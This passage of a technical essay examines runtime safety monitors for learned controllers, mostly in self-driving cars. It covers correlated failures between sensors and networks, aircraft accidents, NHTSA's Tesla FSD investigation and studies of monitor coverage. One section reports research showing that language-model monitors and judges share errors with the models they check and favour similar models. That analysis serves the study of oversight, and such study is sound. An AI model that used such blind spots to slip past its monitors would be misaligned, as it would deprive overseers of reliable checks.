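| Clocks | A jump in a shared clock puts moving objects in the wrong place | Use two clocks and compare them |
| Calibration | A workshop sets up both sensors with the same misplaced target | Use separate procedures |
| Maps | Both channels ignore a stopped lorry because the map shows a bridge there | Give the monitor no map |
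| Training data | Neither network has trained on overturned vehicles | Collect the data separately |
| Labels | Annotators followed one guide that left out people in wheelchairs | Write separate guides |
| Requirements | The specification covers only pedestrians taller than 80 centimetres, and a child is crawling | Have another team derive the monitor's requirements from the hazards |
| Designers' assumptions | Both teams assume that nobody walks on a motorway | Check the assumptions against accident records |

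A second kind of sensor deals with only some of the physical causes near the top of the table and none of the causes in the last four rows. A simple rule-based monitor uses no training data or labels, so it avoids the problems they cause, but its designers can still leave the crawling child out of the requirements.

Keeping teams apart can also make one common cause of failure less likely and another more likely. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important way to find mistakes in the requirements.

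### Two aircraft accidents

In the following two airliner accidents, sensors that were supposed to back each other up failed from a common cause. Neither accident involved a learned controller.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The aircraft had three, but they were of the same type and flew through the same ice. The computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a surprised crew to fly the aircraft. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the pilots had raised the nose and the aircraft stalled.

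Comparing sensors failed to catch a fault on an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in southern France on 27 November 2008, during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to the BEA, workers had rinsed the aircraft days earlier without protecting these sensors. Water got into two of them, froze during the flight and held them at nearly the same angle. The third was correct, but the aircraft's systems rejected its reading because the other two agreed.

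The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test its automatic stall protection, which depended on those readings, and the aircraft stalled. A fourth sensor of the same kind might have frozen too. A check against airspeed could have exposed the fault, because an aircraft in level flight needs a larger angle of attack as it slows, but the two frozen sensors hardly moved.

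## How often do different networks and sensors fail on the same situations?

Accidents show that separate channels can fail together, but a safety calculation needs a figure for how often they do. The usual figure is the correlation of the two channels' failures, written ρ. It is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If each channel fails in a fraction p of situations, the probability that both fail is:

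P(both fail) = ρp(1 − p) + p² ≈ ρp + p²

The approximation holds when p is small. The first term is the covariance from Littlewood and Miller's formula, and only the second remains when the channels are independent.

With p = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is 1 in 100 million. The channels therefore fail together about 100 times as often as they would if they were independent, even though researchers in most fields would treat a correlation of 0.01 as zero.

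Dividing the formula by p gives the share of the controller's failures that the monitor also misses, which is about ρ + p. For rare failures, ρ therefore limits how much a monitor can catch. With p = 0.0001 for both channels, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Joint failures per 100 million situations | Controller failures that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 99.98% |
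| 0.01 | 101 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 6,000 | 40% |

The figures in the last column hold only if both channels fail equally often. If they don't, ρ can be moderate even when one channel fails every time the other does. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, version 20 failed on every input that version 8 failed on, but the correlation between their failures was only 0.59 because version 20 also failed on many other inputs.

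### Networks that classify the same images

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured ρ for pairs of small neural networks. The networks classified images from either EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters in 26 classes, or CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and machines. The two networks in a pair could differ in their training images, number of layers and the method that set their starting weights. The researchers trained every combination ten times.

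ρ was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs when both networks learned from the same images, and fell to about 0.58 and 0.65 when they learned from separate sets. Adding a layer or changing the starting weights made almost no difference. Statistical tests rejected independence for every combination.

Networks in the most diverse pairs of letter networks were wrong on 10.4% of images. If they had failed independently, the second network would have been wrong on 10.4% of the first one's errors, but with a correlation of 0.58, the figure is about 62%. For photographs, where the networks were wrong a third of the time, the figure is about 77%.

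These results support the National Academies' advice that the team testing a learned system should collect its own data. They also suggest that a monitor's designers gain little from using a different architecture alone. The benefit of separate data may be smaller than it looks, because the networks trained on separate images were also less accurate, by about 1.5 percentage points on letters and 6 on photographs. Some of the fall in correlation may therefore come from weaker networks making additional, unrelated mistakes.

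Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how confident the two networks were. For the most diverse pairs, ρ was at least 0.98 on the more confident half of the letter images, but only 0.27 on the least confident eighth. So when one network was wrong on an image that both classified confidently, the other was almost always wrong too. Confident errors are the silent failures that a monitor most needs to catch. Some of the overlap may come from labelling mistakes in the dataset, though, because two networks that correctly read a mislabelled letter both count as wrong.

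The researchers then tried to reduce the overlap by adding a training penalty whenever one network gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty on the letter networks reduced ρ to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of their combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. The strongest penalty brought ρ below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A different type of penalty made the correlation negative but improved the combined result less than the first type had.

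Adding more networks did not solve the problem either. With five letter-recognition networks, all five were wrong at once on about 4% of images. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on a few images per million.

One experiment came closer to using different sensors. It used three-dimensional models of handwritten digits from the 3D-MNIST dataset and gave each of five networks a flat view from a different angle. The average correlation was 0.24, without any penalty. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of digits, compared with 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Different views seem to help much more than different architectures, but the comparison with the letter networks is loose because each network here was wrong on about a quarter of the digits.

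All these networks were tiny, and none was tested on finding pedestrians in a street. No pair combined a real camera with a real lidar, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their results do not directly apply to such pairs. A correlation measured between networks that are wrong on 10% of images may also not hold between channels that fail once in 10,000 situations.

### Proving that the correlation is low enough

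Gottschalk and colleagues studied whether redundancy could make safety testing affordable. They used Germany's road deaths in 2019 to estimate how much labelled data it would take to show directly that a car's perception is much safer than a human driver. Their most optimistic estimate was 1.5 trillion camera frames, which would cost about 1.16 trillion euros to label, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Two independent channels would reduce the number to 52 million frames. If the channels' errors were slightly correlated (ρ = 0.01), the test would need 37 billion frames, about 700 times as many.

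The same calculation applies to Mobileye's claim that each of its channels needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data. In the earlier example, the target was one dangerous perception failure in 100 million hours, and two independent channels each needed about 30,000 hours of failure-free testing. If ρ is 0.01, each channel can fail at most once in a million hours, so each needs about 3 million hours of testing. If ρ is 0.6, each needs about 180 million hours, which is more than half the 300 million needed to test a single fused system.

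Engineers would also have to show that ρ is that low. To keep most of the saving, ρ must be about as small as p, each channel's failure rate, which is 1 in 10,000 hours in this example. Showing with 95% confidence that a correlation is below r takes roughly 3/r² observations. If each hour counts as one observation, that is 3/0.0001², or 300 million hours, the same as the direct test. Gottschalk and colleagues derive this result in general form, so the saving disappears whatever the target. Independent channels would fail together once in 100 million hours, so a much shorter test would probably contain no joint failures even if the true rate were several times too high.

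Engineers can speed up the test by driving in fog and low sun, then weighting the results by how common these conditions are. This measures the simultaneous failures they already suspect, but it could miss an unknown weakness that both channels share.

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) are more optimistic in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. They calculated how much testing several sensors with majority voting would need, and found the testing feasible if the sensors' errors depend only weakly on each other. Their case study used synthetic data, so it cannot show whether real sensors meet that condition. Berk (2018) lists the dependence between errors of different sensor technologies as a question for future work.

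### Cameras, lidar and radar

Sensors that work on different physical principles should have a much lower ρ than two networks reading the same image. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's approach, goes further, stating that some pairs have "completely non-correlated errors". Its example is a radar and a camera. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while the camera has the opposite strengths. The paper acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the camera misses objects while the lidar detects objects that aren't there because of the particles in the air. That is plausible for light spray, but a lidar in dense fog also misses objects.

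Weast likewise assumes independence. He puts a human driver's crash probability at 2 in 100,000 and squares it to get 4 in 10 billion for two channels that are each as good as a human. If the channels' failures had a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the rate would be 2 in 10 million, or 500 times higher.

Testing each sensor separately in bad weather does not give ρ. A camera and a lidar that each fail in 1% of driving may never fail together, for example if the camera fails only in low sun and the lidar only in spray. They may also always fail together, if both fail only in fog.

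Fog weakens camera and lidar signals at the same time. Lidar loses more because its pulse crosses the fog twice, while light from an object to the camera crosses it once. In fog where a person can see about 50 metres, an object 30 metres away keeps about 10% of its contrast for a camera, and about 1% of the lidar pulse survives the round trip. Radar loses very little over this distance. Airborne dust also scatters light much more than radar waves. Heavy rain affects radar more than fog does because raindrops can be nearly as large as its 4-millimetre wavelength. Wet snow can also build up on the radar's cover.

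Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, counted coincident losses on real roads, using recordings published by Audi. An image classifier searched about 41,000 camera frames for degraded images and flagged 3,455. The researchers then inspected the lidar data for each flagged frame and rated the damage as none, low or high. Without the frames that the classifier had flagged by mistake, their counts give these rates:

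| Problem in the camera image | Frames | Lidar also degraded | Lidar severely degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 8% | 0.1% |
| Spray, fog or other particles | 623 | 68% | 29% |
| Underexposure | 94 | 55% | 15% |

Severe lidar damage was about 200 times as common in frames with spray or fog as in overexposed ones. A single value of ρ for a camera and a lidar would average over these conditions, so it would depend on where the car drives. Two sensors whose failures are nearly independent in a desert city could regularly fail together on a wet motorway.

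The low figure for overexposure is weak evidence about a car driving into low sun. In many of these frames, the sun was out of view and only the sky was too bright, which affects neither the image of the road ahead nor the lidar. All the recordings were from well-lit daytime scenes, so underexposure came from dark objects. Some of these objects, such as black signs, also left gaps in the lidar data because they reflected too little laser light.

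Zendel and colleagues inspected the lidar data only where the camera image was degraded. Without the rate of lidar damage in the other frames, nobody can calculate ρ from their counts. They also rated data quality, and a detector may still find a car in a degraded image or miss one in a perfect image.

*VaLID* (2024) tested several camera and lidar detectors on KITTI, a collection of street recordings. The lidar detectors performed better overall, but the camera detectors found some objects that a lidar detector had missed. *DeepFusion* (2022) gives examples of heavily hidden cars that a lidar network missed and a network with both lidar and camera found. With a camera added, a radar network also found parked and distant cars that it had missed with radar alone. These examples show that the misses do not overlap completely, but they were selected, so they cannot be used to estimate how often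 the misses overlap.

Measuring how often two detectors fail together requires comparing their results object by object. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for a camera detector and a lidar detector, and uses each object's attributes to explain their disagreements. A monitor could catch the failures where the detectors disagree, but to estimate ρ, engineers also need to count the objects that both miss. Driving datasets probably undercount these because annotators usually work from the same sensors' recordings, so an object that neither sensor recorded will also be missing from the labels.

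Software can also make two sensors fail together when physical conditions would affect only one. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested networks that process camera and lidar data jointly. When the lidar points on objects had a 50% chance of disappearing, performance fell by about half, even though the camera images still showed the objects. Lidar-only networks lost about as much. With no lidar points at all, the fused networks detected nothing. This supports Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's argument that early fusion can waste a sensor, although newer networks may make better use of the camera.

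*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats it as reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. It predicts that this assumption will fail for some software and calibration faults. For example, a calibration error can put objects in the wrong place while each sensor still appears healthy.

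### Shared errors among large models

A vision-language model that checks a robot's progress may share training data with the robot's own policy, since both may be built on models trained on much the same web text and images. Researchers have measured shared errors mainly among language models answering written questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about robots and cars.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports the same kind of ρ as Gottschalk and colleagues. The average correlation between two leading models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of tests that such models mostly pass and 0.38 on a harder test. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found values between about 0.38 and 0.65 for five models solving 500 practical calculations. Models with different errors can correct each other, so the paper treats the partial overlap as an advantage. But if a monitor and a controller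 had a ρ of 0.4 and both failed rarely, the monitor would miss about 40% of the controller's failures.

Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk that a larger group will fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a standard statistical model used the pairwise correlations to predict how often every language model in the group would be wrong on the same question. The predicted rates were 0.1% for the easier mix of questions and 0.5% for the harder test, but the measured rates were 3.3% and 3.0%. These rates are based on few questions, and according to the paper, this method overstates the gap. Some gap remained even with only one language model from each company.

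Two models that are both wrong can still trigger an alarm if their answers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often the wrong answers match. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement among 15 models, which chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

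Better models do not seem to have more independent errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, k is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, and both are wrong on 5% of questions instead of the 1% expected by chance. When two models are equally accurate, k is the same as ρ. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every answer.

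They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best, mainly on multiple-choice questions. The 2026 results show that substantial overlap remains in newer models, but not whether it is still growing.

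Buying the monitor from another company may therefore help only a little. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the two leaderboards, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. After corrections for extreme values, the correlation between two models' average errors was about 0.65. Asking one model several times averaged out its random variation but did not remove this shared error.

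*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from three companies have an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting probably exaggerates the overlap in errors, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared errors also affect models that judge other models' work, a task closer to monitoring. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated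 models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. They recommend measuring a judge's error rate against known correct answers separately for each model it evaluates. For a monitor, that would mean repeating the measurement whenever engineers replace the controller.

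## Can a perception system tell from its own data that it is blind?

A monitor that reads the same camera images as the controller helps only if it still works when those images are bad. Tesla has used this kind of internal monitor on public roads since 2021, when it began moving to cameras alone and added software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the images. The software alerts the driver, who is then supposed to take over. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has spent two years investigating whether the software works.

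### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency described the possible defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In November, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), and Tesla's reply included an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

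When NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed the alleged defect to the monitor, which it suspected of failing to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. It now counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor either missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA learned of further crashes of this kind from Tesla's answers, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

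The controller and its monitor therefore failed together, as sceptics would expect when both depend on the same cameras. But crash records would show this pattern even if the monitor almost always worked, because when it warns in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate.

On the same day, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 cars and added six more incidents to examine. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. It has not yet ordered a recall or concluded that the cars have a defect.

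### What Tesla's update might have changed

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency's concerns cover both the original and updated monitors.

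The three-out-of-nine figure describes only what the update might add, not the updated monitor's total coverage, because the original monitor prevented none of the nine crashes. If the original monitor dealt with 90% of dangerous losses of visibility and the update dealt with a third of the rest, coverage would rise to about 93%. Nine cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of the original monitor's failures, the true share that the update could affect might be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The update also wouldn't necessarily prevent the crashes it affected, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds to it.

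### The July 2026 request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, which refer to two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Both appear to be trained classifiers, since the agency asks for the size of their training sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the threshold at which each triggers. It also asks which conditions the monitor cannot recognise at all.

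The most useful figures to request for judging the monitor are its counts of correct alarms, missed conditions, false alarms and cases where it correctly raised no alarm. Suppose Tesla tested it on 1,000 scenes with dangerous glare and 100,000 ordinary scenes, and it flagged 900 of the dangerous scenes and 500 of the ordinary ones. It would have detected 90% of the dangerous scenes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. No such figures for Tesla's monitor are public. They would measure only how well it recognises conditions that Tesla's annotators had labelled, not whether the driver had time to act.

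NHTSA is also asking Tesla to explain why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime, and to share any tests of whether drivers still noticed the message. A monitor could detect glare perfectly and still fail to get the driver's attention.

"Radar Saves Us" has attracted the most attention, although its contents are not public. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to design changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency has asked for the related emails, meeting notes, technical reports and test records, and an explanation of how the document relates to the design changes. NHTSA's interest makes it likely that the document discusses what radar contributed in some situation, but does not show that Tesla's engineers thought removing radar was a mistake.

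Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. The extension did not cover the four counts or the mileage figures. Whether Tesla met either deadline is not publicly known. An October article, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), describes the investigation as still under way.

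Tesla's answers may never be fully public. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the investigation page held 55 documents, and nearly all were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

### What nine crashes cannot show

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often the monitor fails. Nine failures would be an excellent record if glare, fog or dust had dangerously degraded the cameras' view 10,000 times, but a terrible one if that had happened 12 times. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would give a crash rate per mile. To estimate the monitor's failure rate, the agency would also need to know how often the cameras' visibility became dangerously poor, including when the driver took over or the road was empty. A fair comparison with human drivers would need their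 crash rate in similar visibility.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office also wrote in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from the company's records.

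The driver was also responsible for the car in these crashes. Tesla tells drivers to supervise FSD at all times, so an attentive driver should have noticed the glare or dust without an alert. NHTSA replies, in effect, that drivers may not have known that conditions were beyond what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks Tesla about public statements that could have misled drivers. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk answered that it "can operate in all conditions". When another user asked about texting while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, had already questioned a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

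Who is responsible for a crash is a separate question from whether the monitor worked. A driver may be legally at fault for a crash that a working monitor would have prevented, and a robotaxi has no driver to supervise it.

No published test has shown that radar would have prevented these crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that radar would detect obstacles beyond visual range, and that automatic emergency braking might have prevented some of the crashes. This is plausible where FSD missed a moving vehicle ahead, but less certain for a stationary vehicle, whose echo the software might have discarded, or for a pedestrian, who reflects much less of the signal than a car does.

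NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests in reduced visibility before and after the change to cameras, and for any comparisons between versions. These could provide the first direct evidence, but the driving software has changed so much since 2021 that simply comparing crash rates would not isolate the effect of radar.

### The photon-counting claim

Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which, in NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. Tesla has published little technical detail, but the phrase most likely means that the network receives the camera sensor's raw readings, before the usual processing turns them into a picture for people.

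Raw sensor readings could help a great deal in some kinds of glare. Suppose a pixel can register up to 10,000 photons, and it reads 9,000 for the bright background and 8,500 for the slightly darker edge of a stopped car. If the usual processing turns every reading above 8,000 into pure white, the edge disappears from the picture, but the raw readings still contain it. Random variation in a photon count is roughly the square root of the count, here about 95, so a difference of 500 is easy to detect.

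If direct sunlight would send 50,000 photons to each of two pixels that can record only 10,000, both read 10,000, and the raw readings are as useless as the picture. A shorter exposure can bring the readings back into range but loses detail in darker areas. In fog and dust, much of the light from the object never reaches the lens. Raw readings may preserve a faint contrast that ordinary processing would lose, but no processing can recover a contrast that is weaker than the noise.

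Photon counting improves the controller's perception, so it could reduce the failures the monitor has to catch. It could also give Tesla good reason to raise the monitor's alarm threshold, because the old one would produce needless alerts if FSD can now drive safely in glare it couldn't handle before. But if FSD still can't drive safely in some kinds of glare, the higher threshold would remove the warning there too. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds for this reason. It also asks Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved object detection.

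The investigation so far is better evidence about Tesla's monitor than about internal monitoring in general. An image saturated by sunlight is easy to recognise, but it is hard to judge how much glare or dust is dangerous to the particular network being monitored, and to do so in time for someone to respond.

### Unusual images and wrong answers

Researchers can test that judgement more cleanly on stored images, because they know the correct answer for each one. Many of their tests, however, have measured whether a monitor can recognise out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the network's training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued that a safety monitor should instead recognise the inputs on which the network is wrong.

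A monitor can detect every unfamiliar image and still miss most of a network's errors. Suppose a network gets 5% of 900 familiar images wrong (45 errors) and 30% of 100 unfamiliar images wrong (30 errors). A monitor that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one would get a perfect score in the usual test. But it would catch only 30 of the 75 errors, or 40%, and 70 of its 100 alarms would be for images the network had handled correctly.

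Guérin and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on widely used image datasets. A monitor that was very good at recognising unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by this ability did not identify the one that was best at detecting errors. Monitors also improved when their training data left out the images that the network got wrong. This makes sense because a monitor should not learn what normal operation looks like from the network's mistakes.

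Dario and colleagues scored their runway monitors by the errors they caught. Together, the three monitors caught about 48% of the errors while rejecting roughly 41% of all images, whereas rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only about one in four rejected images was a real error, compared with one in five among all images. This may be partly because any one of the three monitors could reject an image, so their false alarms added up. A single monitor with a well-chosen threshold might have done better.

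Yang and Wang's rule-based monitor caught 94% of the silent failures in its simulated tests, but its task was much narrower, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better. A monitor's score depends heavily on which failures it is tested on, so internal and external monitors need to be tested on the same ones.

### A comparison nobody seems to have made

No published experiment appears to compare a monitor that has its own sensors with a good internal monitor on the same natural failures, with both set to the same false-alarm rate. The runway study comes closest, but its only monitor with separate sensors checked just the aircraft's position and attitude, which is a poor substitute for pointing a second sensor at the runway.

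Results from separate experiments cannot fill the gap. Bansal and colleagues tested their lidar monitor by deleting an obstacle from the learned system's output. That test would have been unfair to an internal monitor, because the network itself ran normally and its internal values would have shown nothing unusual. Antonante and colleagues compared the outputs of several sensors, but did not also test a monitor that read the camera network's internal values.

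A fair experiment would drive a car with cameras, radar and lidar past targets whose positions engineers already know, in glare, fog, dust and ordinary conditions. The researchers would collect every case in which the camera network missed a target, then check which monitor raised an alarm in time. Suppose they collected 400 misses, with these invented results:

| | External monitor catches it | External monitor misses it |
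|---|---|---|
| Internal monitor catches it | 230 | 50 |
| Internal monitor misses it | 90 | 30 |

The external monitor caught 320 of the 400 cases and the internal monitor caught 280. The evidence that this difference is real comes from the 140 cases that only one monitor caught, 90 by the external monitor and 50 by the internal one. If the monitors were equally good, each should have caught about 70 of these, and a split as uneven as 90 to 50 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand experiments.

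The table would also show whether a car should carry both monitors. The external monitor alone misses 20% of the failures and the internal monitor alone misses 30%, but together they miss only 7.5%. A car maker that already has an external monitor could then judge whether the internal one catches enough additional failures to justify its additional false alarms.

Tesla may be able to run a version of this experiment cheaply, because some of its older cars still have the radar that an update switched off. Engineers could record the radar signal on a test track while FSD drives on cameras alone, then count how often the radar detected a vehicle that both FSD and its monitor missed.

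## How much may a safety argument claim for the monitor?

Suppose a car maker tested its monitor and found that it averts 99% of the controller's hazardous failures. That figure may not hold for the life of the car, but relying on it would greatly reduce road testing. If the target is at most one crash in 100 million kilometres, the controller could then fail once in a million kilometres, and about 3 million kilometres without a failure would show with 95% confidence that it fails no more often than that. Testing the whole car to the same target would take about 300 million kilometres. Engineers could check the monitor separately by staging 300 hazards in simulation and confirming that it averts them all. Whenever they retrained the controller, they would repeat only the 3-million-kilometre road test and keep the 99% figure.

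Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory" because coverage depends on the mix of failures, and retraining changes that mix. They found no earlier study of how improving a learned controller affects its monitor, so they conducted one.

### A safer controller with a less effective monitor

The researchers trained a network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. Each version attempted the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. All five versions had the same lidar monitor, a conventional program that tracked objects between successive measurements and estimated their relative speed.

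The researchers recorded each trip without the monitor, then replayed the same commands and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Repeating the trips with the monitor on throughout would have been misleading, because a needless intervention could slow the car so that it never met the original hazard. Alarms before those two seconds counted as false and had no effect, so the monitor could not cause a crash in this study, only prevent one.

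The clearest comparison is between stages 2 and 5, the two safest versions of the controller:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

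At every traffic level, the additional training made the controller safer on its own but made the controller and monitor together less safe. With twice the vehicles, the stage 5 controller crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each had the monitor.

Splitting the crashes into those the monitor averted and those it missed explains the result. In the easiest traffic, the monitor averted 0.38 crashes per kilometre at stage 2 and missed 0.12. At stage 5 it averted 0.165 and missed 0.125. The controller had learned to avoid crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and the crashes the monitor missed were about as frequent as before.

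An engineer who applied the stage 2 coverage to the stage 5 controller would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual figure of 0.174. Reusing the stage 1 coverage at stage 2 would have worked in the easiest traffic, where coverage stayed at 76% while the controller's crash rate fell from 0.95 to 0.50. The engineer could not have told from the controller's own crash rate which of the two updates had changed the coverage.

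Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Even their best controller crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in the easiest traffic, and a mature car might behave quite differently. They also trained the network only once. The 18% figure is uncertain too. Even if all 600 trips with doubled vehicle traffic had ended in a crash, the monitor would have missed only about 150 crashes at stage 2 and 240 at stage 5. With counts that small, chance alone could easily change the comparison by 10%. The fall in coverage, however, is much larger than chance would explain, and it appeared at all four traffic levels.

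Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a better controller. The nearest parallel is *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), which tested monitoring on a simulated walking robot subjected to pushes lasting up to a tenth of a second. Monitoring cut the fall rate by 69% for a degraded controller (from 37.7% to 11.7%) but by only 31% for a healthy one (from 0.63% to 0.44%). The monitor could again prevent less with the better controller, but the healthy robot still fell far less often overall, so there was no reversal. The parallel is loose because a degraded controller differs from one at an earlier stage of training.

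Changes to the machine can also invalidate a monitor's record. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), a shield with outdated settings allowed collisions, mainly when the simulated machine had weak brakes or a high mass. Updating the settings removed the collisions, but the shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

A safety argument therefore needs a figure for the controller and monitor together. Ferreira and colleagues describe three measures that Guérin and colleagues proposed for this: the safety that the monitor adds, the hazard that remains with it running, and the availability lost to its interventions. In the traffic with twice the vehicles, the monitor averted 0.52 crashes per kilometre at stage 2 and 0.31 at stage 5, while the remaining crashes, which are what matter to the passengers, rose from 0.17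 to 0.20. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) extends the requirement to the fallback, and calls for joint checks of detection errors, response delays and the possibility of recovery whenever the controller, monitor or fallback changes.

### Training the controller on the monitor's alarms

An alarm marks a situation that the controller may have handled badly, so it is an obvious source of training data. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends creating new training scenarios from what monitors find. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) retrained a controller on data from the safety controller that repeatedly overrode it, to make control switch between the two less often. In the microgrid experiments of *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and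 Hybrid Dynamics*, similar retraining slightly improved both safety and performance.

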